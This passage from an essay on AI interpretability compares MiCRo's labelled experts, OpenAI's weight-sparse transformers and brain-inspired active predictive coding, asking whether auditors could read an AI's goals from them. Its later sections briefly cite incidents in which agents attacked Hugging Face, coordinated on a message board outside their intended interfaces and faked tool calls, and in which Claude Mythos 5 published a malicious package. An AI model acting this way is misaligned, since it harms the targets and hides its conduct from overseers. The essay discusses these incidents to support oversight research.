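In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, training determines what each expert does, and Cook and colleagues found that the roles varied between training runs. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns the roles in advance. Its design, MiCRo, starts with a pretrained language model and splits each layer into four experts, named Language, Logic, Social and World after four networks in the human brain.

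The model then goes through a curriculum, a planned sequence of further training that encourages each expert to specialise. A router sends each token to an expert. Users of the finished model can override the router, for example by favouring the Social expert over the Logic expert, to change how the model responds.

Ablations suggest that the experts specialise. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed one, scores fell substantially on benchmarks that require its skill. This is evidence that the experts play a causal role, which has not been shown for TopoLM's clusters. MiCRo also matched or outperformed comparable models on GSM8K (school maths problems), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and CogBench (which measures how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's).

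AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing an irrelevant expert sometimes helped. MiCRo, for example, did even better on maths benchmarks without its Social expert, which suggests that this expert made no hidden contribution to maths. For some tests, however, the reported score is the best obtained by removing either one expert or none, so it cannot be lower than the intact model's score. The comparison with another model is still fair because both had this advantage. But a user would have to know in advance which expert to switch off, which is harder in a conversation that changes subject than in a maths exam.

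The researchers also checked the experts with the tests that neuroscientists use to find brain networks. The test for the language network consistently picked out units in the Language expert, and the test for the multiple-demand network mainly picked out units in the Logic expert. The theory-of-mind test did not pick out the Social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues think this is probably because the test has too few examples. The test had also found specialised units in only a few of the ordinary language models they had examined earlier. But the result is equally consistent with the Social expert doing something different from the brain network it is named after.

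Unlike an ordinary model, MiCRo gives an inspector a labelled record of where each token went. The record is faithful in a narrow sense, because the routing determines which expert processes each token. An inspector can also change the route and see what happens, as with the checkpoints that Yang proposes, although a routing label such as "Logic" conveys much less than a checkpoint value such as the amount of a refund.

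The computation inside each expert is as opaque as before. For the sum 36 + 59, the record might show that the Logic expert handled the digits. Researchers would still have to trace the computation within that expert to discover that the model had estimated the size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Having less to search would be a real gain, but they would face the same kind of problem.

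### Removing weights without imitating the brain

In Nainani's experiment, most of the benefit came from sparsity, which doesn't depend on where neurons are. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took sparsity much further in language models and did not use positions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every grid and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

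Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. Bricken and colleagues had earlier limited how many neurons could be active at once and found that individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. Gao and colleagues also limited activity, to about one value in four, but they mainly constrained the connections.

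To see whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value.

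On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead disabled the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, whereas Hanna and colleagues had tested only whether their circuits were sufficient.

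A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so the researchers worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. The one for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, and they could explain every step. Early in the model, one neuron becomes active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

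### A prediction from a circuit

The second circuit determines whether to close a list of numbers with one bracket or two. Two are correct if the list is inside another list. An attention head measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A second head tests whether the average is high enough for two brackets.

This method can fail on longer lists because the average falls as tokens without open brackets are added. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A nested list with two open brackets in its first 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a simple list with one has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list reaches 40 tokens with no more open brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model will misclassify it as simple.

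Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the complete model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a simple list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the flaw was not unique to sparse models.

This comes close to Sharkey and colleagues' standard for understanding a mechanism, which is to use it to predict behaviour on new inputs. A safety auditor would also want this kind of result, because the researchers found a failure by studying the model's internals and then knew which inputs would cause it. Knowing that a model has a Logic expert, or a cluster of verb units, supports only much coarser predictions, such as that removing the Logic expert will lower maths scores.

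The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, was less clear. The researchers believe that two attention heads pass this information along in two steps, but they could interpret only part of the circuit. They had also chosen all three tasks because the circuits looked simple.

Finding a circuit without knowing the task in advance would be harder still. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so someone might be able to find it just by following the connections. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task. An auditor searching for dispositions that nobody intended would face this problem, because they would have no list of tasks on which to look for them.

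### The price of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. The researchers expect better training methods to reduce this somewhat, since many neurons currently become permanently inactive during training. But they also see fundamental limits, and think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

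At a fixed size, making the model sparser makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, because training can choose from more positions for those weights. So far, the researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. GPT-3, from 2020, has thousands of times as many parameters.

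Sparse models might still help people understand ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model. They connected the two with bridges, small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's at each stage. They then changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the one for single marks and sent the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

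The readable model may compute things differently from the original, as may the replacement models used in circuit tracing. To discourage this, Gao and colleagues run mixtures of the two models during training, with some stages from each, and require the output to match the original's.

Covering everything a frontier model does in this way would be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, and using the result in a safety case. Nobody knows how small the circuits for such behaviour would be. Even in the existing sparse models, concepts in more complex tasks are still somewhat spread across parts that also do other work, and the explanation of a complex behaviour in a capable model would be enormous. The researchers think people may need automated tools to make sense of it, and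 they acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

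## A foundation model built on the plan of the brain

Gao and colleagues kept the transformer's design and removed most of its connections, whereas Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) want to change the design. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, they argue that foundation models lack three features of the brain: actions closely tied to predictions, a hierarchy that builds complex tasks out of simple ones, and a memory of particular episodes. They think adding these could reduce hallucination, energy use and "threats to safety and trustworthiness due to lack of interpretability".

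The paper is a perspective article that draws on neuroscience and earlier AI research. It reports no experiment on interpretability and presents the design's benefits as possibilities or hypotheses. Much of its evidence that language models plan badly comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to current ones. Judging whether the design would be easier to understand requires examining its logic and smaller systems that share parts of it.

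### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain perceives and learns. In Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 version, higher areas of the visual cortex send predictions down to lower areas, and the lower areas send back the errors. The brain uses these errors to revise its current estimate of the world quickly, and to adjust its connections slowly so that later predictions improve.

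Suppose an area holds an estimate r and predicts the signal from the area below as w × r, where w is the strength of a connection. If r is 2 and w is 3, the prediction is 6. The real signal is 9, so the error is 3. A simple rule raises r by 0.1 × w × error, or 0.9. The prediction is now 8.7, and the error falls to 0.3. Another rule adjusts w similarly, but in much smaller steps, so r follows the current scene while w changes only with repeated experience.

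Language models also learn by reducing their errors in predicting the next token, which Rao and colleagues regard as a form of predictive coding. But a language model normally uses these errors only during training. According to the theory, the brain also uses its prediction errors from moment to moment to correct its current beliefs.

Researchers have found neurons in visual and auditory areas that respond to predictions or prediction errors, which supports the theory as an account of the brain. But a machine built this way might still be hard to understand. If the theory is right, the brain already works this way, and neuroscientists still cannot interpret most of what it computes.

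### Adding actions

The 1999 theory left out action, although people move their eyes about three times a second and what they see next depends on where they look. Rao (2024), in *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex*, extends it to active predictive coding, or APC. Each area of the cortex now has two networks. A state network f predicts the next state of the world from the current state s and action a, and a policy network π chooses an action from the current state:

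s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

a(t) = π(s(t))

A state is an estimate of something the system cannot observe directly, such as its location in a building. An action can be a muscle movement or an abstract step such as "open the door". The policy network sends a copy of each action to the state network, which predicts the next sensory input. The system then uses the prediction error to correct the state. The two networks can also run in a loop without moving anything, which lets the system simulate a plan before carrying it out.

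The state network has to learn the effects of actions. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) gives the example of babies, whose seemingly random movements could teach a network which sensations follow each action.

Higher levels do more than send predictions down. If S and A are the state and action at one level, they generate the functions of the level below:

f = Hₛ(S)

π = Hₐ(A)

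Hₛ and Hₐ can be hypernetworks, networks that produce the weights of other networks. The abstract action "open the door" would then produce a policy for opening doors. This policy runs until it reaches its sub-goal, runs out of time or meets an error it cannot resolve. Control then returns to the higher level, which chooses the next abstract action. The higher level can instead feed a constant context signal into the lower network, which changes what that network computes without producing new weights.

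### A trip to the grocery store

Rao and colleagues illustrate the hierarchy with a trip to buy ripe avocados. The top-level goal is to go to the grocery store. The next level divides it into sub-goals, such as walking to the door, walking to the garage, and getting into the car and driving. Getting into the car divides further into opening the car door, sitting down, closing the door and putting on a seatbelt. The lowest level controls muscles. The sub-goal "drive to the store" may last twenty minutes, while the states at the lowest level change many times a second.

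At the store, the system presses an avocado and compares the feel with its prediction. Rao and colleagues point out that a language model can write "This avocado is soft" without having learned what pressing a soft avocado feels like.

An episodic memory, modelled on the hippocampus, sits above the hierarchy. It stores an episode as a vector that combines what the system sensed, where it was and what it did. It also helps maintain the overall goal while lower levels work on the details.

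If people could decode all these signals, an auditor could read the following:

| Signal | Example | What an auditor could learn | What she would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Buy ripe avocados | What the system is working towards | Whether it has other aims |
| Sub-goal | Get into the car and drive | Which step it is on | Why it chose to drive |
| Predicted state | The avocado will give when pressed | What it expects its action to do | What the prediction is based on |
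| Chosen action | Press gently | What it is about to do | Which features of the state led to this choice |
| Stored episode | Last week's avocados were hard | Which experience it could draw on | Whether the memory affected today's choice |

The predicted state may be the most valuable of these signals for safety. A record of actions alone does not show whether a system expected the harm it caused. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to search the agents' messages for their expectations, whereas a state network would produce expectations in normal operation.

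### Inside the hierarchy or attached to it

Rao and colleagues describe two ways to include a language model. In one, it would be a hierarchy alongside others for vision, touch and body position. Policy networks would control which tokens it produces, and the states of the other hierarchies would influence its predictions.

Alternatively, developers could attach an existing language model to a separately trained system of state networks, policy networks and memory. The language model would receive compact summaries of the system's state and turn them into language, tool calls and high-level reasoning. The state and policy networks would handle all prediction and control in the physical world. This would let companies keep using the models they have already invested in.

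The attached version has a serious drawback for an auditor. The language model would be describing a summary of what other networks had computed, so its explanation of why the system pressed an avocado could be fluent but wrong. The language model would also still produce the tool calls, and would be as opaque as before. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted through software and did not need to control a body. A similar agent with this design could make its most dangerous decisions in the language model.

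If the language model were inside the hierarchy, policy networks would choose the tool calls, and an auditor could try to read the goals behind those calls. But Rao and colleagues say that each state network "could be a transformer". If so, the modules themselves would be opaque, and the argument that the system is transparent would depend on what passes between them.

### Four premises

Rao and colleagues do not explain step by step why their design would be more interpretable. The argument seems to need four premises:

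1. Each part has an assigned role.
2. It keeps that role through training.
3. People can read the signals between parts.
4. Nothing relevant bypasses those signals.

If all four are true, an auditor can follow what the system is doing without understanding the computation inside each part. But if information can bypass the signals, the auditor may get a clear account that leaves out the important part.

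### Assigned roles

The state and policy networks have different roles because researchers train them differently. State networks learn to reduce prediction errors, while policy networks learn to choose actions that earn rewards or succeed in planning.

This separation could be useful for safety. Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then use rewards to change the same weights. Rao and colleagues object that the second step makes the model less faithful to its data. If rewards changed only the policy networks, training would not directly reward the state networks for misrepresenting the world, and an auditor would have more reason to trust what she decoded from them. Amodei gives a similar reason for not training a model on the results of interpretability tests.

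*Active Predictive Coding* (Rao, Gklezakos and Sathish, 2022) shows that the separation can work in a simple case. The agent had to navigate a simulated building made of two types of room, each three squares by three. It learned eight abstract actions, one for reaching each corner of each room type. To plan, it sampled random sequences of four abstract actions, used its higher state network to predict where each sequence would lead, and carried out the first action of the best one. In one example, it reached the goal with 3 abstract actions instead of planning 12 single steps.

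When the researchers moved the goal, the APC agent combined the same actions in a new order. A conventional agent that had learned a single policy did worse when the goal moved and had not recovered after 500 episodes. The APC agent's knowledge of the building was evidently separate enough from its current goal to use for other goals.

However, a role such as "choose actions" is broad enough to describe both a policy network that helps a customer and one that deceives him.

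### Whether training preserves the roles

The navigation experiment provides little evidence about whether parts keep their roles. The researchers chose the room types and sub-goals themselves and trained the levels separately, so the roles had little opportunity to change.

In the same paper's vision experiments, the system learned more of the division on its own. It reconstructed 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and clothing from small glimpses. The higher level chose three regions, each 14 pixels across, and the lower level took three 7-pixel glimpses in each. The higher level learned to cover the important parts of the image, and the lower level learned to look at smaller parts, such as pieces of a stroke. On digits, the error fell from 0.0114 with one level to 0.0085 with two. On clothing, it was 0.0138 in both cases. The researchers fixed the region and glimpse sizes, so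 the system did not learn the whole hierarchy on its own.

A related design allows a better test. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, trained up to four levels together. Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below, in its own learned representation. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. Planning with three levels raised its success rate from 18% to 73% and required less computation.

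The researchers trained probes on the finished models to see what each level represented. The robot's location was easy to recover at every level, but the position of its legs became harder to recover at higher levels. In another environment, the higher levels did not retain the position of a distracting object that sometimes jumped to a random place. The researchers had not specified this division. Each level tended to keep the information it could predict over its own time span.

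This division appeared only where some parts of the environment changed much faster than others. In the tasks with robot arms and blocks, the fastest part changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, and the levels kept much the same information. It is unclear whether text or the work of software agents has a large enough difference in speed.

Even if the division succeeds, an auditor would have to inspect the lower levels too, because the higher levels drop brief, unpredictable details. That makes sense for leg positions, but a harmful command can also be brief.

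Rao and colleagues also want the system to keep learning after release. During an offline "sleep" phase, it would replay stored episodes, sometimes in new combinations, and update its networks. A module might therefore change after an audit, and the auditor would have to check it again.

### Reading the signals

The signals in the navigation experiment were readable because the researchers had built them that way. Each sub-goal was a list of numbers with a single 1, and the position of the 1 identified the corner the agent should reach. The higher state consisted of an image of a room and the room's location in the building.

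The vision system sent the lower level two kinds of signal. One was a location, which anybody could mark on the image. The other was a list of 32 learned, unlabeled numbers that determined how the lower level would explore that location.

Rao sees an advantage in signals like these 32 numbers, because new combinations can generate new policies. If one vector produces a policy for walking to the door and another produces a policy for walking to the garage, a vector halfway between them might produce a useful policy that has no name. For abstract concepts such as family relationships, Rao suggests signals that take one of a fixed set of values, like symbols. These would be easier to read, but the system could no longer blend them as freely.

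Other agents also have a manager network that sets sub-goals and a worker network that carries them out, and they differ in the same respect. In *S3* (2026), the manager specifies a target as a change from the current state, so an observer can compare the target with where the worker ends up. *MRS* (2025) describes an agent called Director, whose manager chooses a learned code. A decoder turns the code into a target state, but that state is itself part of a learned representation. Zhang and colleagues had to train decoders afterwards to turn their system's sub-goals into pictures. An auditor would need to check that such pictures showed everything important, as with any post-hoc method.

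*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes agents with sub-goals in human language, and others with logical rules that list what must be true before a sub-goal and what will be true after it. *DHP* (2025) displays its agent's plans as trees of subtasks and calls the agent "highly interpretable". In use, however, the agent expands only the first branch of its tree, because it needs only the next step. An observer can therefore see its larger goals and its immediate target, but not its whole plan.

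A readable sub-goal also does not explain why the agent chose it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that some current methods select sub-goals with "limited transparency" into why they were chosen and how they affect the learned policy.

To test whether a label captures everything in a sub-goal vector, researchers could decode the vector into words, build a new vector from those words alone, and give it to the lower level in place of the original. If the agent then behaved differently, the original vector probably contained something the words left out.

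### Ways around the signals

A sub-goal specifies where the lower level should end up, but usually not how it should get there. A system told to obtain avocados might buy or steal them. In *S3*, the worker's reward depends on how close it gets to its target. Such a reward favors buying over stealing only if the target includes having paid.

The lower level might also make its own plans. A small network can do little before it has to pass on a result, but a large transformer can do much more. Making each module more capable could therefore make the signals between modules less informative. The same problem limits chain-of-thought monitoring.

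The navigation agent had little capacity for such hidden planning. Its lower policy network had only three layers. It did not yet have a trained higher policy network, so it chose its abstract actions by explicitly comparing sampled sequences. Its plans were readable partly because it lacked this higher network, the component most likely to obscure the reasons for its choices.

Practice also lets a system bypass the signals. Rao describes how a system can use its state networks to simulate the results of several actions, then train a policy network on the plans that succeed. Next time, the policy network can choose an action directly, with less computation. The system might still predict the result of that action, but an auditor could no longer see which alternatives it had considered. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggested that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space.

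Hypernetworks make it harder for auditors to explain the computation inside a module. An ordinary transformer uses the same weights for every prompt, but in an APC system with hypernetworks, the lower level's weights depend on the current higher-level state and action. A circuit that researchers find while the system is opening a door may therefore not exist while it is driving.

### What agents with separate parts already reveal

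Many AI agents already combine a language model with separate planning, tools and memory. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and a "society" of specialised agents that communicate in ordinary language. Rao and colleagues call such agents' actions "pseudo-actions" because the same model generates both predictions and action tokens. But the interfaces between these agents' components are often easier to read than learned vectors.

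In *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), who work for the company Aampe, propose an agent for communicating with customers. One module learns which approaches work for each customer and puts its conclusions at the start of a language model's prompt, where a person could inspect them. The language model then writes the messages. Wheeler and Jeunen claim that clearer boundaries between modules make an agent's behaviour more interpretable, but acknowledge that the modules can be hard to coordinate and that errors can spread from one to another. An inspector would still have to find out how the language model used the information in its prompt.

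GPT-5 directs each request to a suitable model. Rao and colleagues consider this routing similar in function to parts of APC. A record of it has the same limit as a record of MiCRo's routing.

Real incidents are a harder test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face isolated, so the message board that later revealed their motives bypassed the intended interfaces. An auditor who watched only the channels in the design would have missed the board. Some agents also faked tool calls, which shows that a readable signal is useful only if the system acts on it.

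When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, its tool calls showed what it had done, but investigators struggled to establish whether it believed the target was real. If the model had had a separate state network, they could have examined that too. They would have needed a reliable way to decode the network's state, and evidence that the policy network had used that state instead of computing a different one itself.

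APC research has recently moved closer to language. In *Multi-Modal Natural Intelligence through Active Predictive Coding*, Duan, Sathish and colleagues (2026) report that their model can parse a sentence into a hierarchy, infer the speaker's goal and act to achieve it. They suggest this approach could lead to more interpretable AI.

Researchers could test this claim with an audit like the one Marks and colleagues designed. They could plant the same hidden objective in an APC agent and in a conventional agent of similar ability, then give one group of auditors the signals between the APC agent's modules and another group the conventional agent's transcripts. If both groups found the objective equally often, the readable sub-goals would add little to what people can already learn from a conventional agent's reasoning and tool calls.
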